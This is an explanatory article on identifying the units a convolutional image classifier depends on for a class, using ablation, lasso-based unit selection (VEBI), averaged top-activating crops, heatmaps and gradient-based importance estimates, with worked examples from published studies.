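# Finding the units an image classifier relies on for a class, by ablation and averaged visualisations

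## What the method asks and what a reader needs to know first

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "ski resort" or "bedroom". One common design, the convolutional neural network, passes the picture through several layers of small pattern-matching filters. Training sets the filters' numerical weights by repeatedly correcting them over a large collection of labelled photographs. Engineers don't assign a role to any filter, so anyone who wants to know how a trained network recognises a particular class has to work it out afterwards. One way is to switch filters off, a step called ablation, and record how much worse the network gets at recognising that class. The next step is to look at averaged pictures of whatever made the important filters respond.

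### From a photograph to class scores

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a network that sorts photographs into 205 kinds of scene. The network is small by present standards and easy to follow step by step. Its input is a 227-by-227-pixel colour image, stored as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue.

The first layer has 96 filters, each a block of 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. The network places a filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products, and sets the total to zero if it is negative. It repeats this at four-pixel steps across and down the image, producing a 55 × 55 grid of numbers called activations. This grid is the filter's activation map, with high numbers where the image resembles the filter's pattern and low numbers or zeros elsewhere.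 A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood, moving two positions at a time, which shrinks each map to 27 × 27. The smaller map still records that a pattern occurred, but less precisely where.

Filters in the second layer take these pooled maps as input instead of pixels, so they can respond to arrangements of first-layer patterns. Later convolutional layers build on the layer below in the same way. After five convolutional layers and a last pooling step, the photograph has become 256 maps of 6 × 6, or 9,216 numbers. Two fully connected layers follow, with 4,096 neurons each. Each of these neurons takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer below and outputs one number instead of a map, so its output has no position. A "unit" is either one filter (also called a channel) of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer.

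The final layer produces one number per class, the class score or logit. A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

If three classes have scores of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If the third score rises from 1 to 5, the first class's probability falls to 46.8% even though its score has not changed. So it matters whether an experimenter records scores or probabilities.

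A unit's receptive field is the region of the photograph that can influence one position of its activation map, and it grows with depth. In the first layer it is 11 pixels wide, the width of the filter. Pooling spans three neighbouring positions, which lie 4 pixels apart, so the field widens to 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels. Applying the same rule up to the last pooled layer gives 195 pixels, most of the image. Zhou and colleagues measured the region that matters in practice by covering one 11 × 11 patch of an image at a time, at about 5,000 places, and noting where this changed the unit's activation.

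| Layer | Units | Size of each map | Receptive field in theory (pixels per side) | Measured (pixels per side) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 96 | 27 × 27 | 19 | 17.8 |
| Second pooling | 256 | 13 × 13 | 67 | 37.4 |
| Third convolution | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 | 52.1 |
| Fourth convolution | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 | 60.0 |
| Last pooling | 256 | 6 × 6 | 195 | 72.0 |

In the bottom row, the 72-pixel square has about a seventh of the area of the 195-pixel square, so most pixels in an image crop the size of the theoretical field have little effect on the unit.

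### Two questions that need separate answers

The method asks which units a network's decisions about a class depend on, and what each of those units responds to. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, divides techniques into those that intervene in a network and those that only observe it. Answering the first question requires intervention, but observation is enough for the second. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty of establishing dependence with the example of a unit that activates on trees. The match may be a spurious correlation, or the unit may play a causal part in what the network does.

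An early experiment showed that the part of an image a strongly active unit responds to can differ from the part that most affects the classification. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph of a car. At each position, they recorded the activity of the most strongly responding unit in the top convolutional layer and the probability of the correct class. The unit responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

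Larger counts point the same way. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave every unit a class selectivity,

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on its preferred class and μ_rest its mean over all the others. A unit that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else scores 0.5; a unit that responds to bedrooms alone scores 1. They then ablated units one at a time. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity hardly predicted the damage (a rank correlation of 0.095), and many highly selective units had minimal impact. In networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was negative, at −0.428. One possible reason is redundancy, where several units carry the same information and the loss of one changes little. Another is the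 yardstick, since Morcos and colleagues measured damage over all classes together. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing a single unit can badly hurt a few classes even where selectivity is a poor guide to overall accuracy. Some of the units that looked idle may have been idle only on average.

The opposite case, in which a unit has influence but no clear picture, takes more care to establish. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) summarises the Morcos results by noting that units critical to the computation were as likely to have ambiguous tuning as clear tuning, where "tuning" means tuning to a class. A unit with low class selectivity can still have a clear picture, as would one that responds to grass wherever it appears. Polysemantic units are better candidates because they respond to several unrelated features,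 so no one picture describes them.

### Where the parts came from

Ablation is modelled on the lesion study in neuroscience, in which researchers damage a region of the brain, observe a deficit in behaviour, and infer that the region is involved in producing that behaviour (*Causal Abstraction*, 2023). In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to a digit classifier small enough to inspect whole, with 20 units in its first hidden layer and 94.6% accuracy. Removing unit 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points overall and by more than 80 on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Unit 19 had the most easily named role, because removing it mostly affected the digit 1, but overall accuracy fell by only 11.6 points, about a quarter of the effect of unit 12. Removing unit 6 lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Removing unit 3 lowered it by 25.4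 points overall but improved recognition of the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

Engineers also use "ablation study" to mean removing a component of a design to show that it is useful. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) separates that purpose from the neuroscientific one of learning what the parts of a trained model do. Zeiler and Fergus ran an engineering ablation study when they deleted whole layers and retrained each reduced network from scratch. Retraining lets the remaining layers compensate for the deleted ones, whereas the method described here leaves the other weights unchanged.

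The visualisations come from a separate line of work. To visualise a single activation, Zeiler and Fergus set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations backwards to the pixels, a procedure they called a deconvolutional network. The result shows which structures in the image produced the response. They displayed each unit's nine strongest responses side by side, and in one case nine image patches with little else in common turned out to share grass in the background.

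Zhou and colleagues then asked paid online workers to name the common theme in the 60 images that most strongly activated each unit of the scene classifier. Many units in the last pooled layer had become object detectors, including 15 for buildings and 6 for different kinds of lamp, though the training data had labels only for scenes. Of the layer's 256 units, 115 detected no object.

Asking people is slow, so Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the naming in *Network Dissection*. They assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes, with most labels marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the threshold that its activations exceed only 0.5% of the time. They then enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the image, kept the region above the threshold, and compared it with the region labelled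 as a given concept. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either, with both counts summed over all the images. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

That threshold is low. If the unit's region and the concept's region each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough, since 77 / 1,923 is just over 0.04. Even so, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for low-level patterns. A unit that responds to something outside Broden's vocabulary gets a poor score even if its pictures are clear.

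*Network Dissection* also contains the cleanest evidence that clear pictures and usefulness are different properties, since a network can work just as well with units that are mostly hard to describe. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units of a layer and replaced each with a random mixture of all of them. The mixing can be undone exactly, so no information is lost, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. In a longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the later layers on top of the mixed units and reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% with the original ones.

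In 2020 Bau and colleagues combined removing units with labelling them. They used a scene classifier whose last convolutional layer has 512 units, and tested how well it told ski resorts from all other scenes, a task on which guessing scores 50%. The classifier scored 81.4% with all units in place, 64.0% without the four most important units, and 53.5% without the top twenty. The labels of the top four were snow, mountain, house and tree.

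### The steps in order

*Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars, 2017) presents a procedure that automatically selects the units relevant to each class and shows each unit as an average picture.

1. Shortlist the units that could plausibly matter for the class, which cuts hundreds or thousands of candidates to a number that one can test properly.
2. Remove each unit on the list by overwriting its activation with a value that carries no information about the image (zero, the unit's average, or its value on another image), which yields a damaged network to set beside the intact one.
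3. Measure the class accuracy drop, the fall in accuracy on images of that class, which ranks the units by how far the network depends on them.
4. Visualise each important unit through its top-activating crops, the image patches on which it responds most strongly, or through heatmaps that mark the contributing pixels, which supplies the raw evidence of what the unit responds to.
5. Average the crops or heatmaps pixel by pixel, which gives a single picture where shared structure stands out and the rest blurs.
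6. Test whether changes to the pictured feature, made in the image itself, move both the unit's activation and the class score, which connects the picture to the decision.

### Three claims a finished analysis might make

Suppose a unit's averaged visualisation looks like snow, and removing the unit lowers the classifier's accuracy on ski resorts. An author could make three different claims about this unit, each requiring different evidence.

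The claim "this trained network needs the unit to recognise ski resorts" rests on steps 2 and 3, and holds only for one set of weights and one set of test images. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing single units cannot show whether a network has to learn such units to perform well, and that redundancy can make the results misleading even for the network being tested. The damage is also often easy to repair. After Meyes and colleagues ablated up to 80% of the filters in a layer of a large photograph classifier, a single round of retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, so the task did not require those filters even though the trained weights relied on them.

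"The unit detects snow" is a claim about the unit's responses, and top-activating crops only partly support it. They show that the strongest responses fall on snow, but not whether the unit also responds, a little less strongly, to clouds or white walls, or whether it fails to respond to snow in shadow. Bau and colleagues tested an aeroplane unit more fully. On photographs from ImageNet, a separate collection not used in training, a simple threshold on that unit distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

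An ablation result and an average picture do not together show that the network uses snow to recognise ski resorts, which is usually the conclusion people want. Ablation removes everything a unit passes on, so if the unit responds strongly to snow and weakly to bright open sky, its average picture will show snow, but the class score may depend on the sky. The snow reading is plausible because snow, mountain, house and tree are unlikely to top the list of ski-resort labels by accident. Settling the question requires removing the snow from the photographs, leaving the sky, and measuring how the unit's activation and the ski-resort score change.

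## The published procedure that joined selection, ablation and average images

Oramas and colleagues combined shortlisting, removal and averaging in a single procedure, published as a preprint in 2017 and a conference paper in 2019. The procedure needs only the class labels already used in training. They wanted to avoid both inspecting every unit by hand, which they considered subjective, and relying on labelled concepts, as *Network Dissection* does.

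They applied it to four classifiers. The first classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection with ten classes. The second, a compact network called VGG-F, sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The third is VGG-F trained further to distinguish 13 kinds of cat, from tabbies to snow leopards. The fourth predicts which of 12 places a photograph of a person's outfit comes from. The photographs come from the Fashion144k collection, and the labels are eleven cities plus "North Europe".

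### Choosing units with a sparse linear model

The first step turns each training image into a list of numbers, one per unit. For a convolutional channel, the number is the L2 norm of the activation map, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. A 2 × 2 map with the values 3, 0, 0 and 4 has a norm of √(9 + 16) = 5. If the layer has only two other channels, with norms of 2 and 3, dividing each norm by the layer's total gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. This step, called L1 normalisation, makes layers of different widths comparable. Oramas and colleagues left out the last layers, whose outputs are directly tied to the classes, and joined the lists from the other layers end to end into one vector per image.

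Taking the norm discards where in the image the unit responded. The division also makes every number relative to the rest of the layer. If the third channel's norm rose from 3 to 13, for example, the first channel's share would drop from 0.5 to 0.25 even though its own map had not changed.

The second step tries to predict the class labels from these vectors with a linear model that may use only a few units:

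W* = argmin_W ‖XᵀW − Lᵀ‖²_F, subject to ‖w_j‖₁ ≤ μ for every class j = 1, …, C

- X is a table with a row for each of the m units and a column for each of the N training images.
- L is the table of labels, with a row for each of the C classes and a column for each image. An entry is 1 if the image belongs to the class and 0 otherwise.
- W holds the weights to be found, one for each pair of unit and class. Its column w_j contains all the weights for class j.
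- ‖XᵀW − Lᵀ‖²_F is the total squared error, summed over every image and every class.
- ‖w_j‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights for class j, and μ is the most that this sum may reach.

Both the error and the limit split up by class, so the problem is C separate regressions of the kind known as the lasso. Each non-zero weight in the solution marks a unit as relevant to a class.

A small example shows why the limit leaves few non-zero weights. Suppose a class has two candidate units and the squared error is (w₁ − 3)² + (w₂ − 1)². With no limit, the best weights are 3 and 1. If |w₁| + |w₂| may not exceed 2, the best weights are 2 and 0, so the second unit drops out. Limiting the squares, with w₁² + w₂² ≤ 4, gives roughly 1.90 and 0.63, so both weights shrink but neither reaches zero. The weights allowed by the lasso form a diamond with corners on the axes, and the point of lowest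 error often falls on a corner, where some weights are zero. The weights allowed by the limit on squares form a circle, which has no corners. Raising the lasso limit from 2 to 3 gives weights of 2.5 and 0.5, so the second unit returns. Oramas and colleagues likewise found that a larger μ selects more units, including specialised ones that help with rare examples of a class.

If two units always have identical values, any split of a positive weight between them gives the same error and uses the same amount of the limit, so the regression does not determine which unit to keep or whether to keep both. A weight can also be negative, which means the unit's activity counts as evidence against the class. The weights are not estimates of how much each unit contributes. The shares within a layer add up to 1, so a predicted score can never exceed μ times the largest share. If no unit has a share above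 0.05, a μ of 10 caps the score at 0.5, well short of the label 1 it is meant to match.

Scores that are too small can still rank the images well. Oramas and colleagues measured the ranking with the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random image of the class gets a higher score than a random image of another class. Even small values of μ separated the classes well. This confirms that the selected units carry information about the classes, but it does not show whether the network uses that information.

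### Removing the selected units

To test whether the network uses the selected units, Oramas and colleagues set their activations to zero and measured mean classification accuracy. With μ at 10, the selection produced sets of 92, 46, 104 and 248 units for the four classifiers. They also ran the selection on convolutional layers alone, which gave 101, 28, 111 and 180 units in the same order. As a control, they removed randomly chosen units from the same layers. Accuracy fell more when they removed the selected units than when they removed random ones. It also fell more with the sets drawn from all layers than with those drawn from convolutional layers alone.

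Oramas and colleagues took the last result as a sign that the fully connected layers hold important information. For two of the classifiers, part of the extra damage could come from removing more units (46 against 28, and 248 against 180). For the other two, the set drawn from all layers is the smaller one, so the number of units removed can't explain its greater effect. But a fully connected neuron computes its output from the convolutional layers' outputs. Zeroing it may do more damage because it combines information from many channels, not because it holds information they lack.

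The comparison with random units is more important. Selection by regression relies on correlation alone, so it may pick a unit that responds to the grass around the hens even if the later layers don't use that unit. Ablation could detect such a unit, but here it removes the whole set at once. Oramas and colleagues did not report the effect of removing any single unit or the accuracy on any single class.

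If 15 units in the set of 104 caused all the damage, the published test would give the same result as if all 104 had contributed. Averaging over classes also hides differences between them. If mean accuracy over ten classes fell from 90% to 60%, every class could have lost 30 points, or six classes could have lost 50 points each while four lost nothing. The classes must also share units, at least on ImageNet, where even the largest of the four sets would leave about one unit for every four classes. So accuracy on hens might fall because of a unit that the regression had selected for churches.

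The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that units the network relies on are more common in the selected set than among random units from the same layers, so the regression is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist. The experiment doesn't show that a particular unit matters for the class it was selected for. Testing that would have taken only 104 passes over the test images, each with a different one of the 104 units removed, and every pass would have given an accuracy for every class.

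### What the average images show

Oramas and colleagues then made a picture for each selected unit. They found the 100 image patches that produced the unit's strongest responses, cropped each one to the unit's receptive field at the position of the maximum response, and averaged the crops. They took the idea of averaging from earlier research on finding recurring visual patterns in photo collections.

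In the average images for the cat classifier, Oramas and colleagues recognised the dark head of a Siamese, the nose and mouth of a cougar, the fluffy white body of a Persian, and the fur patterns of jaguars, leopards and tigers. Other averages showed only background colours. On the full ImageNet, the averages for coasts, castles and churches showed the outline of the scene, while those for golden retrievers, hens, robins and magpies showed the animal from different viewpoints. On Fashion144k, some averages were patches of green, blue, red or beige. Others showed bare or covered legs, or an upper body with long dark hair, short hair or light hair. One class had strong responses to horizontal black-and-white gradients, which the researchers connected with people in the place that class represents dressing in dark clothes.

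In an earlier study, the outfit classifier guessed locations better than the people surveyed. Oramas and colleagues used these pictures to explain why, saying that the network exploits hair, legs, clothing colours and backgrounds. This seems plausible to me as a list of what the units respond to, but nobody tested whether changing one of these features, such as lightening the hair in a photograph, would change the predicted city.

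The main figure also shows chosen examples. The supplement shows the average for every selected unit of the cat and outfit classifiers, in order of relevance. These averages include the colours of walls and roads, and patches of vegetation, as well as noses and fur.

Most of the units selected on ImageNet are in fully connected layers. Their receptive field is the entire image, so the "crops" for each unit are 100 whole photographs. This probably explains why the averages for coasts and churches look like complete scenes. Oramas and colleagues also seem to have drawn the crops for each class from images of that class. If they did, some of the resemblance doesn't depend on the unit, because any 100 photographs of Siamese cats facing the camera will average to a dark head. Comparing each average with one made from 100 random images of the same class would show how much of the picture is due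 to the unit.

### Heatmaps and the grid artefact

The procedure can also use these weights to explain a single prediction. After the network classifies an image, the procedure multiplies each unit's share by its weight for the predicted class. A unit with a weight of 6 and a share of 0.02 scores 0.12, while one with a weight of 2 and a share of 0.10 scores 0.20, so the second ranks higher. The procedure then produces a heatmap for each of the highest-scoring units. Units with negative weights score zero or less, so the heatmaps don't show evidence against the predicted class.

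Oramas and colleagues drew the heatmap by running the network backwards from the chosen unit to the pixels, as Zeiler and Fergus had done. They used guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way and gives sharper pictures. Enlarging the unit's activation map to the size of the image is simpler, but it is impossible for fully connected neurons, which have no map, and coarse for deep channels. When a 6 × 6 map covers a 227-pixel image, each value stands for a square about 38 pixels wide. Oramas and colleagues suggested that such blurry maps make a network appear to focus on larger regions than it does, and that this may be one reason earlier researchers saw detectors for whole objects and parts.

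Running the network backwards has a flaw of its own, a regular grid that covers the heatmap. Oramas and colleagues traced it to layers whose filters move more than one pixel at a time. The size of this step is the stride. For an input A pixels wide, a filter M pixels wide, a stride S and a border of O added pixels on each side, the width of the activation map is

B = (A + 2O − M) / S + 1

The scene classifier described earlier has a first layer with A = 227, M = 11, S = 4 and O = 0, which gives B = 55. On the way back to the image, each of the 55 positions in a row spreads its value over 11 pixels, and neighbouring positions start 4 pixels apart. Away from the edges, successive pixels therefore receive contributions from 3, 3, 3 and 2 positions, in a repeating pattern. In two dimensions the number varies between 4 and 9, and this unevenness produces a grid that repeats every four pixels.

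The correction is to use a stride of 1 in the backward pass. For the sizes to match, the map must first be enlarged to the width it would have had with a stride of 1 in the forward pass, A + 2O − M + 1, which is 217 in this example. Oramas and colleagues enlarged it by repeating the nearest value. Each pixel away from the edges then receives the same number of contributions, 11 × 11 = 121, and the grid disappears. However, the heatmap no longer follows the exact steps of the forward computation.

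The improvement is easiest to see in the lower layers. Oramas and colleagues also ran a numerical test, covering patches of the image at places sampled from the heatmap, up to 30% of the most relevant area, and recording how the network's confidence changed. The difference from ordinary guided backpropagation was much smaller in this test, averaging 2%.

### A test with a known answer

With photographs, nobody knows in advance which part of the image a heatmap should mark. Oramas and colleagues therefore built an8Flower, a set of computer-generated images whose classes differ in ways they chose. They started from a 3D model of an eggplant plant and changed one thing at a time. In the single-6c version, the six classes differ only in the colour of the flower. Double-12c adds six classes in which the same colours appear on the stem, so a classifier has to use both the colour and the part. A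 third version, part-2c, has one class with balls on the flower and another with thorns on the stem.

For each class, they rendered the plant from 40 angles, cut five crops from each picture and rotated each crop by five amounts, which makes 40 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 images. Every image comes with a mask that marks the distinguishing part. They trained a small network on each of the first two versions and compared its heatmaps with the masks, using the same intersection over union as *Network Dissection*. A heatmap has no natural boundary, so they repeated the comparison at a range of thresholds and reported the area under the curve. The scores look low partly because very low thresholds mark too much of the image and very high ones mark only a few pixels.

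| Heatmap | single-6c (%) | double-12c (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected units, enlarged activation maps | 16.8 ± 2.63 | 16.1 ± 1.30 |
| Selected units, guided backpropagation | 21.3 ± 0.77 | 21.9 ± 0.72 |
| Selected units, guided backpropagation with stride correction | 22.5 ± 0.82 | 23.2 ± 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.5 ± 0.25 | 14.8 ± 0.16 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 19.9 ± 0.61 | 19.4 ± 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 15.6 ± 0.57 | 14.6 ± 0.12 |
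| Guided Grad-CAM++ | 19.6 ± 0.65 | 19.7 ± 0.27 |

Grad-CAM and its variants, in the last four rows, don't select units. They weight the maps of a convolutional layer by how strongly the class score depends on them. The first three rows use the same selected units and differ only in how they draw the heatmap, so comparing them separates the effect of the drawing from that of the selection. The stride correction adds 1.2 points on single-6c and 1.3 on double-12c, not much more than the variation between the five repetitions. Replacing enlarged maps with guided backpropagation adds 4.5 and 5.8 points. The way the heatmap is drawn therefore accounts for much of the score, and with enlarged maps the selected units do no better than plain Grad-CAM on single-6c. Oramas and colleagues also pointed out that, unlike the competing methods, theirs needs a selection step and a choice of μ.

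This is stronger evidence than the photographs provide, because the classes in single-6c differ only in the flower's colour. However, the mask marks where the distinguishing feature is, not what it is. A unit that responds to petal shape, whatever the colour, could produce a heatmap that fits the mask perfectly and yet be useless for telling the six classes apart. The test also did not remove any units, so it does not show whether the network depends on the units with the best heatmaps.

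Oramas and colleagues also checked whether the heatmaps depend on the class, because other researchers had found that guided backpropagation can produce much the same picture for any class. They generated explanations of a tabby photograph for the predicted class and for randomly chosen classes, and the highlighted regions differed. In the cat classifier, the explanation for "jaguar" marked only features that a jaguar shares with the tabby in the picture. The comparison was by eye, and it favours the procedure, which selects different units for different classes, so the pictures will usually change even if the backward pass takes no account of the class. They acknowledged that the backward pass serves only to show where the selected units respond, and that a better method could replace it.

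### Whether the same units come back

Later papers call the procedure VEBI, after the initials of its paper's title. *FICNN* (2023), a framework for comparing interpretation methods for convolutional networks, lists VEBI as one of only two methods that interpret already trained networks and produce findings that can also explain individual predictions. The other, Critical Subnetwork, looks for class-specific units one class at a time.

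Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2024), in *Deep Model Interpretation with Limited Data*, tested how much the selection depends on the images used to make it. They applied VEBI to three larger ImageNet classifiers, VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet50, first with the full training set and then with subsets containing 5% to 50% of it. They drew some subsets at random and chose others with methods for finding a representative sample, known as a coreset. One of these methods keeps the images whose distance from the class average is close to the median, and another uses a graph of similarities between images to keep the sample varied.

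They again set the selected units to zero and measured accuracy. With 5% of the data, the result differed from the full-data result by 7% on average, and larger subsets came closer. Random subsets did about as well as the carefully chosen ones.

Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas then compared the activation maps of the units selected from each subset with those of the units selected from all the data. They measured the difference as an angle from 0, a perfect match, to π. For random subsets of 10% to 50%, VEBI's angle averaged 0.003 on ResNet50, 0.017 on VGG19 and 0.033 on ResNet18. ICE, which breaks the last layer's maps down into a few components, scored between 0.50 and 0.64 on the same networks. VEBI looks extremely stable by this measure. However, the measure first finds the transformation that best aligns the two sets of maps, so two lists with few units in common can still match closely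 if their units carry similar information.

Counting the units that appear on both lists is a stricter test. On ResNet18, the lists differed most in the deeper layers, where one would expect the units most closely tied to particular classes. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas examined some of the units that appeared only when they used a subset, and found that these also responded to parts of the image relevant to the class. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because small differences in the data can change which of several near-duplicates the lasso keeps.

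A unit's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't matter. One remedy is to fit the model on several random subsets of the images and count how often each unit is selected. Ten fits, each on a tenth of the images, take about as long as one fit on all of them, because Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas give the regression's computational complexity as n × d² for n images and d units.

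## Shortlisting units before removing them

Removing units one at a time takes one run of the network per unit per image. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so testing a layer of 512 channels on all of them takes 512 × 50,000 = 25.6 million runs. Removing a unit doesn't change the earlier layers, so a program can store the layer's activations once for each image and recompute only the later layers.

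This works best late in the network, where the maps are small and few layers remain to run. Storing 512 maps of 7 × 7 values at four bytes per value takes about 100 kilobytes per image, or 5 gigabytes for the whole set. The first layer of VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier, has 64 maps of 224 × 224 values. Storing these for the whole set takes about 640 gigabytes, and almost the entire network has to run again for each unit.

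*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) reports that VGG-16 took 68.3 milliseconds to process 16 images on a graphics card of the time. At that speed, testing 512 channels on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes 25.6 million full passes, or about 30 hours, and testing all 4,224 of the network's convolutional channels takes about ten days. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so testing 512 channels on one class takes 25,600 passes, or under two minutes. Anyone interested in one class and one layer can therefore skip the shortlist. A score that is quick to compute becomes necessary when the search covers many layers and classes, or includes groups of units (512 channels form 130,816 pairs).

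### The exact answer in the last layer

Many classifiers end with global average pooling, which replaces each map in the last convolutional layer with its mean, followed by a single linear layer. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) uses this design and treats the linear layer's weight as the unit's importance for a class. The score of class k is

z_k = b_k + Σ_u w_k,u a_u

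where a_u is the mean activation of unit u, w_k,u is its weight for class k, and b_k is a constant. Setting unit u to zero deletes one term of the sum, so the class score falls by exactly w_k,u a_u. The margin over a rival class j, z_k − z_j, falls by (w_k,u − w_j,u) a_u.

Removing a unit can change a class's score and its margin over a rival class by very different amounts. If a unit has a mean activation of 2 and weights of 1.5 for "ski resort" and 1.4 for "mountain", removing it lowers the "ski resort" score by 3.0 but the margin over "mountain" by only 0.2. If these were the only two classes and the initial margin were 1, the probability of "ski resort" would fall from 73% to 69%. Removing another unit with the same activation but weights of 0.2 and −1.0 lowers the "ski resort" score by only 0.4 but the margin by 2.4. This second unit matters mainly because it lowers the "mountain" score,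 so a ranking by the drop in "ski resort" score would put it far below the first.

*Salient ImageNet* (2021) uses the class-score version for shortlisting. For each class, it multiplies each unit's average activation by its weight and keeps the top five of the 2,048 units in the last layer of a ResNet-50. Subtracting a rival class's weight first would add almost no computation, but it requires choosing a rival.

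Research on heatmaps faces the same choice. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) compares the explanation for the target class with one for a virtual class that stands for all the others. Another option, discussed in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025), is to start from the softmax probability instead of the class score. The gradient, or rate of change, of that probability with respect to a_u is

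p_k (w_k,u − Σ_j p_j w_j,u)

so the class's weight is compared with an average in which likelier classes count for more. The drawback is that class k is part of this average. When p_k is close to 1, the average is almost equal to w_k,u and every unit scores near zero. The margin over the strongest rival doesn't have this problem.

### Estimates for earlier layers

Between an earlier unit and the class score there are further layers that aren't linear, so no simple formula gives the exact effect. The usual shortcut assumes that the margin M keeps changing at its current rate as the unit's activation goes from a to zero:

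M(a) − M(0) ≈ a × M′(a)

The estimate for a channel is the sum of activation times gradient over all positions in its map. One forward and one backward pass per image give this estimate for every unit in every layer. The estimate is exact in the last layer.

Elsewhere the estimate can be badly wrong. If a network's output depends on a unit's activation a as M(a) = a / (1 + a), it rises steeply at first and then levels off. At a = 9 the output is 0.9, and removing the unit lowers it by 0.9. The gradient there is 1 / (1 + 9)² = 0.01, so the estimate is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, a tenth of the true effect. The estimate can also be too high. If M(a) = max(a − 1, 0) and a = 1.1, the true drop is 0.1 but the estimate is 1.1.

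Averaging the gradient between zero and the current activation corrects both errors. In the levelling-off example, three evenly spaced samples give 0.62 and nine give 0.83; the true value is 0.9.

In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) apply a similar idea to whole layers with a score called conductance. They turn a black image into the photograph in small steps. At each step, they multiply the change in a unit's activation by the gradient of the network's output with respect to that activation. The unit's score is the sum of these products over all steps. The scores of all units in a layer add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the photograph and the black image.

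Conductance and ablation can disagree without either being wrong. Let the output be min(a₁ + a₂, 1), with both units rising from 0 to 1 as the photograph appears. Each has a conductance of 0.5, yet removing either one alone changes nothing, because the other is enough. Activation times gradient also gives zero. A shortlist based on conductance would keep both units for a later test in which they are removed together. (Shapley values, which average a unit's effect over many combinations of removed units, would also credit both.)

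### How well the estimates match real removals

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores with the effect of removing filters from GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, on 100 images. For each image, they removed the ten filters that a score ranked highest, one at a time, and recorded the fall in the class score. The correlation between score and fall was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance, 0.487 for a related score called internal influence and 0.07 for activation alone. They noted that this test favours activation times gradient, because removing one filter closely resembles measuring a gradient. The test also covers only filters that a score ranked highly, so it can't reveal important ones that the score missed.

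Conductance did better when the scores were used to pick units for a class. In this test, small classifiers learned to distinguish five ImageNet classes from only a few units' activations. With five units chosen by conductance, accuracy averaged 68.9% over four such tasks, compared with 56.9% for activation times gradient and 46.5% for activation. With twenty units, the gap between conductance and activation times gradient narrowed, and accuracy was 87.8% and 84.4% respectively.

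Engineers who shrink networks by deleting filters, which is called pruning, have made broader comparisons. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues removed every channel in turn. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues did the same on deeper networks in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019). The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the measured effect, averaged over layers, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

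| Classifier | Activation × gradient | Mean activation | Weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, bird species (2016) | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet (2016) | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet (2019) | 0.87 | not given | 0.65 |
| VGG11-BN, ImageNet (2019) | 0.97 | not given | 0.60 |
| DenseNet-201, ImageNet (2019) | 0.85 | not given | 0.74 |

Part of the improvement in 2019 came from measuring after batch normalisation, a step that follows convolution in many networks and shifts and rescales each channel. In a ResNet-18, measuring before this step instead cut the correlation for one set of layers from 0.955 to 0.275. This is probably because, during training, batch normalisation cancels any change in a channel's overall size, so the gradient with respect to that size almost vanishes.

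Scores from different layers also need rescaling before they can be ranked together. On the bird classifier, the correlation across all layers was 0.14 with raw scores and 0.73 after dividing each layer's scores by their overall size. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) reports a larger distortion for mutual information, a measure of how much a unit's output reveals about the class. Units with higher mutual information tended to matter more within a layer, but less when the layers were pooled.

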